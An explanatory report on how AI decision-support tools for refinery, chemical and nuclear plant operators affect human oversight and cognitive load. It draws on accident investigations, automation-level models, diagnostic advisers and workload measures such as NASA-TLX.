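# Human oversight and cognitive load in AI decision support for industrial operators

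## What industrial operators do and where AI advice enters

Industrial operators monitor and control production processes, in a control room or on the factory floor. In refineries, chemical plants, power stations and factories, some operators now use decision-support software that analyses plant data and offers warnings, diagnoses or recommended actions, but leaves the decision to them. Human oversight here means that the operator notices when the software is wrong and acts in time to prevent harm. Whether an operator can do that depends partly on cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on limited attention, memory and reasoning. Operators' work already involved considerable cognitive load before AI was introduced.

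### One fault, from sensor to remedy

At the front end of a formaldehyde plant, a pump draws liquid methanol from a tank while nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) simulated such a plant in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, and one of their scenarios closely resembles the event described next.

The distributed control system (DCS) is the network of computers that reads the plant's sensors, adjusts its valves and displays data on the control room screens. For each quantity under automatic control, it stores a set point, the value at which that quantity should stay. For example, the controller opens the nitrogen valve a little if the tank pressure drops below its set point and closes it a little if the pressure climbs too high. On a quiet day, this goes on for hours without an operator intervening.

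Now suppose the pressure sensor drifts and reads too high. In response, the controller cuts back the nitrogen while the pump keeps drawing methanol, so the true pressure falls. The controller cannot correct the fault because it has no other measurement of the pressure. Any alarm has to come from another instrument, such as a second pressure gauge or a flow meter on the nitrogen line.

Sensors do mislead operators in this way. In September 2022, a drum at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, overfilled with naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, and the fire that followed killed two workers. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the accident report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a level meter on the drum that inferred the liquid's height from its weight. The meter was calibrated for a liquid about as dense as water. Naphtha is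 only about 0.72 times as dense, so the meter stuck at around 67% when the drum was full and never set off its highest alarm. A radar gauge on the same drum showed the true level. The two instruments had disagreed in the same way during an upset in 2019.

An alarm in the strict sense, such as one on the methanol tank, is a signal that requires the operator to act. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of an industry guide usually known as EEMUA 191, distinguishes alarms from alerts, events and prompts. Each alarm has a priority, which the screen typically shows by colour. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of a chemical engineers' institution, gives the accepted mix as roughly 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. The Centre reasons that if a plant has a much larger share of high-priority alarms, either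 the plant is grossly unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities badly.

The board operator works at the console and is the one who has to respond. At the Toledo refinery, one board operator normally covered five process units and a flare on a 12-hour shift. Field operators, known there as outside operators, did the manual work on the equipment and reported to a shift supervisor. A refinery coordinator ran the control room.

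Low pressure in the tank has more than one possible cause, and the remedies differ. The alarm does not identify the cause, so the operator has to work it out. If the automatic control has failed, the operator must take over the nitrogen valve by hand. If the nitrogen supply has failed, operating the valve will not help. The operator then has to switch to a backup supply, which starts slowly, and adjust the pump's power to hold the pressure in the meantime. Amazu and colleagues presented both cases to their participants.

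The operator then follows the procedure, the written instructions for that alarm. In the simulated plant, each procedure covered troubleshooting, control and evaluation. The operator checks what has failed, switches the valve from automatic to manual, raises the nitrogen flow, then watches whether the pressure recovers. If someone has to operate a valve by hand, the board operator radios a field operator, who can also read a gauge on the equipment and report back. This sequence, from noticing the alarm to checking the result, is the operator's task cycle.

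Safety engineering gives the cycle a formal role. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an alarm that protects against a major accident as part of a chain that also includes the sensor, the operator's response and the equipment the operator then moves. A company may count on such a chain to cut a risk by a factor of up to ten, or by more if the chain meets a stricter standard. The guidance does not settle how reliable the operator is, and it warns that the methods for estimating this require expertise. A plant's safety case can therefore depend on an operator completing the cycle in time under difficult conditions.

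### Alarm floods

The usual benchmark for normal running is about one alarm every ten minutes. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs about that long to assess a situation, correct it and see the process respond. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. By convention, it begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A well-run system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. These figures come from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and from ISA-18.2, an American standard of 2016.

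EEMUA also has a scale, quoted by the CSB, for alarm rates after a major upset. Between 20 and 100 alarms in ten minutes is "hard to cope with". Above 100, the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system.

The standard example is the accident at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. Staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the fluidised catalytic cracker. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the official investigation, describes the next five hours. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief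 system into the flare line, which was not built for it. A pipe failed at the flare drum, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away and exploded. The last fires went out on Tuesday evening.

HSE found that an excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective, and that the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process. It also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarm flood was one cause among several, and we cannot tell from the investigation what would have happened without it. The operators needed to work out that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it, but they had a false valve indication, no overall picture of the process and a stream of alarms.

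Much the same thing happened at Toledo 28 years later, and there the counts are very detailed.

| Measure | Benchmark | Toledo console, 20 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | About 42 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 281, in the two hours before the fire |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1%, over at least 30 days | 69% of the day's ten-minute periods |

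The console registered 3,712 alarms in just under twelve hours. At 5:41 p.m. a board operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull vessel, and naphtha overflowed from the next vessel in line into the fuel gas drum. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, but nobody in the control room radioed the field operators about it until 6:17, after another 55 alarms had arrived. A fire broke out at 6:46, while the valve was still open.

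According to the CSB, six of the 203 alarms that went off in the last hour and a quarter made up nearly half of all activations. Ordinary filtering, such as a short delay before an alarm can repeat, would have removed many of these repeats without AI. The most repetitive alarm indicated high flow into the fuel gas drum from the neighbouring plant, which was where the naphtha was coming from. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Fewer repeats would have made that alarm easier to notice, but somebody would still have had to connect it with the valve opened at 5:41. In the CSB's view, a screen comparing the liquid entering and leaving each unit could have let the operators see the source.

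The refinery's alarm figures had also met the targets in ISA-18.2, the usual standard, in most months of 2022. Those targets allow alarm floods for up to one per cent of a month, or about seven hours, and all seven could fall on one operator in a single shift without breaching the standard. The CSB has asked the standard's publisher to add targets for individual floods.

### On the factory floor

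Many operators never sit at a console, and the alarm benchmarks do not apply to them without adjustment. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that its targets suit large process plants with a central control room, and that other industries need to set their own.

A quality inspector judges individual items. A camera system might mark a weld as defective, and the inspector then accepts or rejects the part. Wrongly rejecting a part wastes it, while wrongly accepting one sends a defective part to a customer, and the two errors rarely cost the same. Operators set up machines between products. They change tools and settings, run a first piece, measure it and adjust. Maintenance involves longer timescales. If a gearbox's vibration has been rising for a week, a technician has to decide whether to stop the line tonight or wait for the planned shutdown.

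These workers can often check advice directly by picking up the part or opening the machine. The board operator at the methanol tank knows the pressure only through instruments and may have only minutes to respond. An inspector may make hundreds of small judgements in a shift, none of which feels like an emergency, and this strains attention in a different way.

### The kinds of AI support

The operators at Toledo and Milford Haven lacked data integration, which combines many readings and records into one assessment of the plant's state. Most AI products for operators offer some form of it, but they differ considerably in how much of the task cycle they cover. The methanol tank can serve as an example for all of them.

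An early-warning model learns how a plant's readings normally move together and flags a departure from that pattern before any single reading crosses its alarm limit. For example, the nitrogen flow at a tank might fall while the pump runs steadily and the pressure reading stays high. The model raises a warning because the combination is abnormal, even though each value is within its alarm limit. A refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, has piloted predictive software for its control room.

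Fault diagnosis then looks for the cause. One established method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of possible causes and their symptoms with a probability on each link. Given low pressure and low nitrogen flow, such a system might rate a failed controller as more likely than a failed supply. Amazu and colleagues cite a version that Weidl and colleagues published in 2005 for industrial root-cause analysis, and point out that the study did not test its effect on human performance, workload or awareness. This gap is common enough to matter throughout the subject, because a diagnosis can be accurate on the data and still be of little use to a busy operator.

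An action recommender suggests what the operator should do. Amazu and colleagues built one for a simulated plant. It displays the steps it rates best in a suggestion box, such as putting the nitrogen valve in manual and raising the flow. It relies partly on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. Participants could follow the suggestions, use the ordinary procedures or mix the two. Process plants hardly used such systems when the study appeared.

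Assistants built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer operators' questions. An operator might type, "What do I do about low tank pressure if the backup nitrogen is out of service?" and get the relevant passage of the procedure with a short explanation. This saves searching through a thick binder, but the operator still has to ask the right question, and someone who has misread the fault will ask about the wrong fault.

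Agents, the newest kind, investigate in several steps and choose each step based on the results of the last. For the tank, an agent could pull up the pressure trend, compare it with the second gauge, search the maintenance log for the last calibration, and report that the sensor has probably drifted. In September 2026 the Texas company ControlRooms launched a product of this type, announced in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. One of its four agents looks for anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms go off, and another proposes solutions from engineering documents and operating procedures. The other two record operators' observations and draft the summary for the next shift. The company reports that its software is live at more than 30 plants, but this figure doesn't show how well operators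 work with the product.

Researchers sort such systems by stage of automation, meaning the part of the work that the machine takes over. An operator who gets an early warning still has to do nearly the whole cycle, while one who gets an agent's report has a finished diagnosis, and perhaps a recommended action, and must decide whether to believe it. That may take less effort, but it is not obviously easier, because the operator did not go through the steps that led to the answer. The operator has to judge the answer from instruments that may have misled the software too, possibly with alarms arriving every few seconds.

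## How analysis and judgement are divided between system and operator

How hard it is to judge a finished diagnosis depends on how much of the work the software did. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree. Most researchers still use the paper's terms to describe how work is split between people and machines.

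### Stages, levels and degree of automation

The first stage, information acquisition, means gathering the data, such as reading the gauges on the methanol tank or picking out the dozen readings that have changed. Information analysis means working out what the data mean together. Decision and action selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means doing it, such as moving the nitrogen valve. The amount of automation can differ between stages. For example, a program might produce a diagnosis on its own but leave the operator to find the remedy.

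Data integration, early warnings and fault diagnosis belong to information analysis, while a recommendation such as "put the valve in manual" belongs to action selection. An operator can carry out a recommendation without forming any view of the fault, but one who gets only a diagnosis has to think about it to choose a remedy.

The idea of levels is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the time, people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. In its now familiar form, the scale describes how a machine and a person share the choice of an action.

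| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
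| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Advisers for process operators mostly sit at levels 2 to 4. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. For example, if an alarm flood keeps a board operator from looking at the tank for a minute, the nitrogen valve stays where it is at level 5 but moves at level 6.

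Critics complained that the scale did not help designers choose a level. Sheridan replied in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant to. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did offer a model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

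Degree of automation combines stages and levels in one ranking. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it works at a higher level within a stage, extends to a later stage, or both. This settles most comparisons, but not all. Suppose one program analyses a tank's readings and announces a single cause, but suggests no action. Another plots the readings side by side and lists a few actions the operator could take. The first program works at a higher level in an earlier stage, while the second reaches a later stage at a lower level. There is no common unit for weighing level against stage, so a company cannot use the ranking to determine which program automates less.

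### One fault, followed through an adviser

The adviser that Amazu and colleagues gave their participants does both analysis and action selection. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains how it uses the tank's readings to recommend a nitrogen flow.

At its core is a Bayesian network. Each node stands for one quantity or condition, such as the nitrogen flow, the tank pressure or the state of the automatic control, and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it (its parents). Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete description of the tank:

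P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

When readings arrive, the software fixes the corresponding nodes at the observed states and recalculates the others.

Many of the tables come from physics. For the pressure, the team used the gas law:

P = (m × 8.314 × 1000 × 298) / (28 × V)

Here P is the pressure in pascals, m the mass of nitrogen above the liquid in kilograms and V the volume of that gas space in cubic metres. The temperature is 298 kelvin, and 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. As the pump draws methanol out, V grows and the pressure falls unless more nitrogen comes in. The model treats 101,200 to 102,600 pascals as safe and anything below 96,800 as certain to make the tank implode. (The paper says "explosion", evidently a slip.) If the pressure starts in the middle of the safe band and no nitrogen is added, it falls to 96,800 pascals once the gas space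 has grown by only about 5%.

The network cannot work with exact pressures, so it sorts them into bands. To fill in the pressure table, the team took 25 sample values within each band of m and V, applied the formula and worked out how often the result fell into each pressure band. Narrower bands would make the advice more precise, but the tables would soon become too large to compute in time. The operator can still read the exact pressure on the ordinary screen, but cannot see which differences in pressure the adviser ignores.

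Now the automatic control fails. Automatic mode is on, which normally means a nitrogen flow of about 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour, but the measured flow is well below that. The adviser tests for such contradictions with a conflict measure. For two readings, e₁ and e₂, it is:

conf = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) / P(e₁, e₂) ]

The numerator is how often the readings would coincide if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they coincide according to the network. A result above zero counts as a conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that automatic mode is on 95% of the time, the flow is this low 2% of the time, and the two coincide 0.1% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 1.9% of the time, 19 times as often, so the measure is positive.

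The adviser then looks for a fault that would make the combination unsurprising. Control valve failures are rare, but if one has occurred, we should expect a low flow in automatic mode. Adding this fault to the evidence turns the measure negative, and the adviser reports a control valve failure.

At this step the operator no longer compares the readings or lists the possible faults. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe only two for the tank, a failure of the automatic control and a failure of the nitrogen supply. A drifting pressure sensor would produce the same pair of readings but is not on the list. The adviser would presumably diagnose a valve failure, even though the valve had responded correctly to the controller, and then plan a remedy based on the false pressure reading. After reading "control valve failure", an operator has less reason to check a second gauge, as they might have done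 when working through the fault unaided.

To get from a fault to advice, the team extended the network into an influence diagram, which adds decisions and values. Decision nodes hold the actions open to the operator, such as switching off automatic mode or changing the nitrogen set point. Utility nodes hold the value of each outcome. For every action a, the software computes an expected utility:

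EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

For each action, the adviser multiplies the value of each possible outcome h by its probability given the readings e, then adds the results. It recommends the action with the highest total. The values are amounts of money, and the team's example is a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. If an implosion cost the same, leaving the valve alone at a 5% risk of implosion would count as a loss of $50,000, compared with $1,000 for an action that cut the risk to 0.1%.

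The adviser displays the fault and its possible consequences, but not the value its model assigns to each consequence. The operator no longer decides how bad one outcome is compared with another.

A remedy that works now may cause trouble in five minutes, so the diagram repeats its model of the tank for ten one-minute steps, with the pressure at each step depending on the pressure and actions at the step before. This spares the operator from having to predict how the pressure will develop, which is hard under stress. But the forecast assumes that the operator will make the right decision at every later step, and the advice does not disclose this assumption. A real operator may be dealing with another alarm in minute four, and the best first move may be different for somebody who cannot return to the tank in time.

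For the failed control, the best course is to switch automatic mode off and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The operator needs a single number, but the diagram is built on bands and can only give a range. A separate program supplies the number. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrinks as the plant's readings move away from their set points. For this fault it gives 5.6, which is within the range, so the adviser passes it on. If it had given 8, the adviser would have discarded the number and kept to the range.

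Mietkiewicz and colleagues adopted this rule because the learning program is a black box. The rule does limit the harm the program can do, but it does not protect against errors in the diagram. If the diagram identifies the wrong fault, its range may be wrong, and the check will then discard correct values. A discarded value would also be informative, since it would mean that two methods give conflicting results for the same tank, but the rule resolves the conflict automatically and the operator does not get to weigh it.

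The operator receives the name of the fault, its possible consequences and an instruction to switch to manual and set 5.6. The ordinary procedure starts with troubleshooting, but the adviser's version includes only the necessary actions. This saves time, but troubleshooting is also how an operator learns what has gone wrong. In the team's tests, people who used the adviser scored lower on one measure of situation awareness.

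The adviser at first misdiagnoses the other tank fault, a failure of the main nitrogen supply. The readings look the same, so it again identifies the control valve as the cause. Ten seconds later it checks again, finds that the flow still does not match the set point, changes its diagnosis to a failed supply and recommends the backup, which takes two minutes to start. An operator who acted at once on the first diagnosis would have begun the wrong remedy.

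Operators often troubleshoot by trying something and using the plant's response to help find the cause, so they act before their analysis is complete. The four stages fit this behaviour poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match observations there. The stages are safer to use for describing software than for explaining operators' behaviour.

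### A language model on top of physics

The formaldehyde-plant adviser gives its operator very little opportunity to ask why. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) tried to provide that opportunity by connecting GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program developed at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The combined system diagnoses faults and explains them, but leaves the choice of action to the operator.

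PRO-AID starts from equations that a healthy plant must satisfy. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that the hot liquid loses must match the heat that the cold liquid gains. The program puts the sensor readings into each equation and computes the residual, the difference between the two sides. A residual clearly different from zero means that at least one of the sensors or components involved in that equation is faulty. Since different faults affect different equations, the pattern of residuals can identify the fault. Where the plant has no sensor, PRO-AID calculates the missing value from other readings and treats the result as a "virtual sensor".

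Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on a loop of molten sodium at Argonne. About 500 seconds into the run, staff added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple, TC 117, at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero in a pattern that matched only a fault in TC 117. The delay occurred because the program is designed to wait until a deviation is too large to be noise.

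The diagnosis comes from the physics, and GPT-4 puts it into words. An intermediate program, the symbolic engine, controls what information GPT-4 receives. This is meant to stop GPT-4 from inventing facts. It also shortens the input, which helps because the model could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time.

The explanations varied in quality. GPT-4's explanation of why the system had ruled out the other faults was that they did not match the signature and would have upset a different set of residuals. This is true, but it mostly restates the rule. The data supported a better argument. All five upset equations use TC 117. Each of the other three thermocouples is replaced by a calculated value in one of the five, and that equation is still upset, so none of the three can be the sole cause. The flow meter appears in all five, so only the equations that were not upset can rule it out.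 An operator could check this argument step by step, which is hardly possible with GPT-4's explanation.

GPT-4's answer about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, is more worrying. It reported that the average was rising and that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time", then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but those reasons would support the opposite conclusion at least as well. GPT-4 was now interpreting statistics and judging the sensor's condition, rather than explaining a diagnosis already settled by physics. Because it wrote as confidently as before, an operator could easily miss the change.

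A current model would probably write better explanations than GPT-4, but the demonstration involved no operators, so it could not show whether people catch a poor one. Argonne National Laboratory now describes a fuller version of PRO-AID that ranks possible faults by probability and does not need the user to list candidates. Argonne also mentions equipment monitoring with data from two American utilities and human factors studies with nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, but gives no results for the studies. The newer version automatically removes a failed sensor from its calculations. This keeps the diagnosis running, but it also means the program decides which evidence to use. If it removed a healthy sensor by mistake, it would base its next diagnosis on the remaining sensors, including the faulty one.

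### Rival diagnoses to compare

PRO-AID explains an answer after reaching it, whereas Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, want operators to help reach it. Nuclear operators have to identify an abnormal condition to choose among many written procedures. Cho and Lee point out that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data and that faulty instruments can give them wrong readings, so their interface presents several candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence level.

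When the operator selects a candidate diagnosis, the screen reorganises the evidence around it. A diagram of the plant colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A table lists the conditions for entering the matching procedure and marks each as true or false. Another panel estimates the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). The operator can click on any item to see the readings and trends behind it.

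Suppose the leading diagnosis is a leak, but one of the entry conditions for the leak procedure is false. The operator can open the rival diagnosis, see whether its conditions fit better, and check the trend that distinguishes the two. The software has done nearly all of the analysis, but the operator must still decide which diagnosis is right. Choosing a response comes afterwards, in a separate module.

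The layout has a weakness, however. The screen first shows a single result in a yellow panel, with the name of the abnormal state and the number of its procedure. The other candidates appear only when the operator selects that result, and a button next to it leads straight to the procedure. An operator with two minutes to spare may well compare the candidates, but during an alarm flood the operator may just press the button, and the interface then works like any program with one answer. Cho and Lee hide the detail on purpose, to keep cognitive load down, and it is hard to see how they could show everything at once. They have yet to test the interface with operators, and experiments are needed to find out whether operators open the list when it matters.

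Similarly, the interface shows the results of its checks on instrument signals only if they find a fault. When no warning appears, the operator cannot tell whether the signals are sound or the check has missed a fault.

### From advice to control

In all of these systems, people operate the valves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) also considers what might come next. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and distinguishes three ways of sharing control.

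In AI-assisted full human control, software may gather and integrate data and possibly select a decision, but a person carries out every action. In joint human-AI decision-making, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act independently. They may work on the same task in parallel, so each must keep the other informed of who is doing what. In full AI-based control, the software runs simple functions automatically, and the operator combines them to complete a task. Ideally, the operator never has to intervene within a function. If something breaks, though, the system must fall back to lower levels of automation and let the operator intervene in detail.

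"Full human control" is a generous name for the first arrangement, since it includes the formaldehyde-plant adviser, which finds the fault, compares the outcomes and picks the flow to one decimal place. The operator controls the valve, but how much control they have over the decision depends on whether they have the time and information to disagree. Full AI-based control relies on people to take over in detail when the software fails, after long periods in which they did no such work. This is one of the problems that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation.

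Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply their framework to GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to enter the control room of an electricity transmission company. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to keep power lines from overloading. Operators get a set of different plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each presented for easy comparison. GridOptions offers only the first arrangement, and its evaluators want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries the more advanced ones. It does not yet quantify its own uncertainty, and operators cannot yet enter their own plan to compare with the tool's. Grid operators planning for the next day also have far more time than a board operator responding to falling tank pressure, so a good experience with GridOptions would not carry over directly to a process plant.

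In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) starts with a different question: whether a system's output can change the plant's state in real time. The functions that can do so make up the control loop, which includes human operators. Bye considers several places where AI might be used in nuclear plants.

The innermost place for AI is the basic automatic controller. Bye mentions a machine-learning program in the chemical industry that controlled the level of a tank where a conventional controller would not work, and says it performed perfectly once trained. Bye could accept such a program if its inputs and outputs are limited enough for engineers to test it thoroughly, and if other systems contain the consequences when it fails. The safety loop surrounds this controller and shuts the plant down in an emergency. Nuclear engineers have been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment in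 the safety loop, and Bye does not consider the loop ready for AI.

In the control room, AI might filter alarms, diagnose faults or guide operators through procedures, and its output then affects the plant through what the operators do. Bye also describes an arrangement in which AI bypasses the control room and acts on the plant directly, although operators may still be able to interrupt it. That might be acceptable for a remote installation whose worst accident would harm few people, but Bye expects normal industrial plants to still need some form of human oversight.

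Maintenance planning and the study of past incidents lie outside the control loop, where engineers have time to check the output and the rules are less strict. But a program can move inside the loop without any change to its software. A program that searches old incident reports for an engineer is outside the loop. If a company connects it to the control room and it advises an operator during an upset, it is inside, and Bye would apply the same requirements to it as to any other adviser there. The ControlRooms agents, which consult plant documents during troubleshooting, illustrate how small this change is.

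Bye is particularly concerned about language models. A model that answers correctly 94% of the time may be good enough for some applications, but nuclear process control works with failure rates closer to one in a million. A human check could in principle close some of that gap, but Bye doubts that this can be taken for granted and asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?"

We need to consider both stages and control loops, because how much analysis a system does is separate from how quickly its mistakes take effect. PRO-AID does a great deal of analysis, but when a maintenance engineer uses it to plan next month's work, its mistakes take effect slowly and somebody may catch them. A simple alarm filter in the control room does much less analysis, but its mistakes can mislead an operator within seconds.

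### Judgements inside the analysis

Software that only provides analysis still makes some judgements for the operator, beginning with which data to use. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, consider nuclear operators who would ask a chatbot about the state of the plant instead of collecting sensor readings themselves. They call this a fundamental shift in how operators work, and warn that people may draw wrong conclusions from errors they do not recognise. Even a chatbot that made no errors would have to select what seemed relevant to the question, so operators could miss something odd that they would not have thought to ask about but might have noticed while going through the readings.

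Ranking alarms involves a judgement about which ones matter. At Toledo, the most repetitive alarm also indicated where the naphtha was coming from. A filter that moved repetitive alarms down the list would have made the screen less cluttered but could have hidden the best clue on it. A filter that kept one copy of the alarm near the top would have helped. Both filters count as information acquisition or analysis in the four-stage model, and neither recommends an action.

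Setting the warning threshold also requires judgement. PRO-AID waits until a deviation is statistically significant, which delayed its warning by about a minute in the sodium test. A shorter wait would give earlier warnings but more false ones. The right balance depends on how much harm a minute's delay could do, so choosing it requires knowledge of the plant and the people near it as much as statistics.

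Prices are the clearest case, because changing one can reverse the advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that lowering the pump power costs $3,000 in lost production and cuts the risk of an implosion from 0.5% to 0.1%. If an implosion costs $1 million, the lower risk is worth $4,000, and the adviser recommends less power. If an implosion costs $500,000, the lower risk is worth only $2,000, and the adviser recommends carrying on. The readings, diagnosis and forecast are the same in both cases, so whoever set the price, perhaps years earlier, made the decision. An operator who sees only the recommendation cannot tell that it was close.

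The division of work has at least three parties, because the people who design and configure a system also judge on the operator's behalf. Operators arguably never made most of these judgements, even before AI. Engineers chose the alarm limits and priorities, and managers decided how much risk to accept. An operator who doubts an alarm limit can look up that one number and compare it with the gauge. But the price assigned to an implosion affects the advice only in combination with hundreds of probabilities, so nobody can work backwards from "set the flow to 5.6" to that price.

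Designers can return some of this judgement to the operator. GridOptions, for example, shows the strengths and weaknesses of several plans and lets the operator weigh them. Its developers still chose which strengths and weaknesses to measure, including grid security and the complexity of each plan. An operator who cares about something else, such as whether the night shift has enough staff to carry out a plan, has to remember to consider it.

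## Cognitive load: what it is and what AI support does to it

An operator has limited attention, and opening a rival diagnosis, checking a second gauge or remembering who is on the night shift all use some of it. Designers of decision support usually hope to free some of that attention by lowering cognitive load. Whether they succeed depends on what new work the software adds, and the answer can also depend on how researchers measure load.

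### What counts as load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention, memory and reasoning. It is also called "mental workload", although some psychologists distinguish the two, as Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*.

Psychologists call the load that comes from the problem itself intrinsic load. Working out why the pressure in a methanol tank is falling, for example, is hard however good the screens are. Extraneous load comes from the way the information reaches the operator, such as when the nitrogen flow is on one screen and the tank pressure on another. Software that puts the two readings side by side removes extraneous load, but it can reduce intrinsic load only by doing some of the reasoning for the operator.

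Cognitive load depends on the kind and difficulty of an operator's tasks as well as their number. Most operators can listen to a radio call while watching a level, but reading a procedure while watching the same level is harder because both tasks use the eyes. A single puzzling fault can take more mental effort than a dozen routine acknowledgements.

Effort is what the operator puts into a task. When demand rises, an operator can try harder, which keeps performance steady for a while, or give up, which leaves demand high and effort low. Fatigue builds up over a shift and makes the same task harder at the end than at the start.

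Stress can rise while cognitive load falls. Afzal and colleagues recorded a trainee electricity operator during a simulated bushfire. The trainee rated the workload at 45 out of 100 while helping to reconfigure the network, and at 10 in the next phase, apparently because others were doing most of the work. The trainee's heart rhythm suggested more stress in that phase, presumably because the situation was getting worse.

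Boredom comes from monotony and can accompany low or high load. Watching for a rare event is both dull and tiring. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who monitored a gauge got worse at detecting changes within five minutes.

Very low load can harm monitoring. An operator with little to do may look at the instruments less often and think about something else. If the pressure in a tank then starts to fall, the operator has to notice it, recall what the plant was doing and begin a diagnosis, all within a minute or two. The operator would be overloaded during those minutes, even though the average load over the shift would be low.

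### How researchers measure it

The most common measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A high score is bad on every scale, so a high performance score means poor performance.

The raw score is the average of the six ratings, r₁ to r₆:

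Raw score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / 6

For the weighted score, the person also compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. A scale's weight, w, is the number of times the person picked it:

Weighted score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose a board operator fills in the questionnaire after an alarm flood. The figures are invented.

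| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 970 |

The raw score is 300 / 6 = 50, and the weighted score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Both are legitimate, so we can compare scores from different studies only if we know which version each team used.

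The questionnaire depends on memory, and a single rating for a whole hour can hide five minutes of very high load. The total score can also fall because a job became less frustrating or less physical, even if it requires just as much thinking. Operators who miss a fault do not feel the load of dealing with it, so they may report an easy shift.

Researchers use a secondary task to estimate how much attention the main task leaves free. Watkins and colleagues, for example, asked participants to tap any of 12 gauges that fell below 20%. If the main task takes more attention, people should respond to the gauges later or miss more of them. But people may also miss gauges because they don't care about them, and the extra task adds load of its own.

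Eye-tracking glasses record which screen an operator looks at and how often the gaze jumps between screens, but they cannot show whether the operator understood what was there. Frequent jumps may indicate confusion, or the procedure may require information from five screens.

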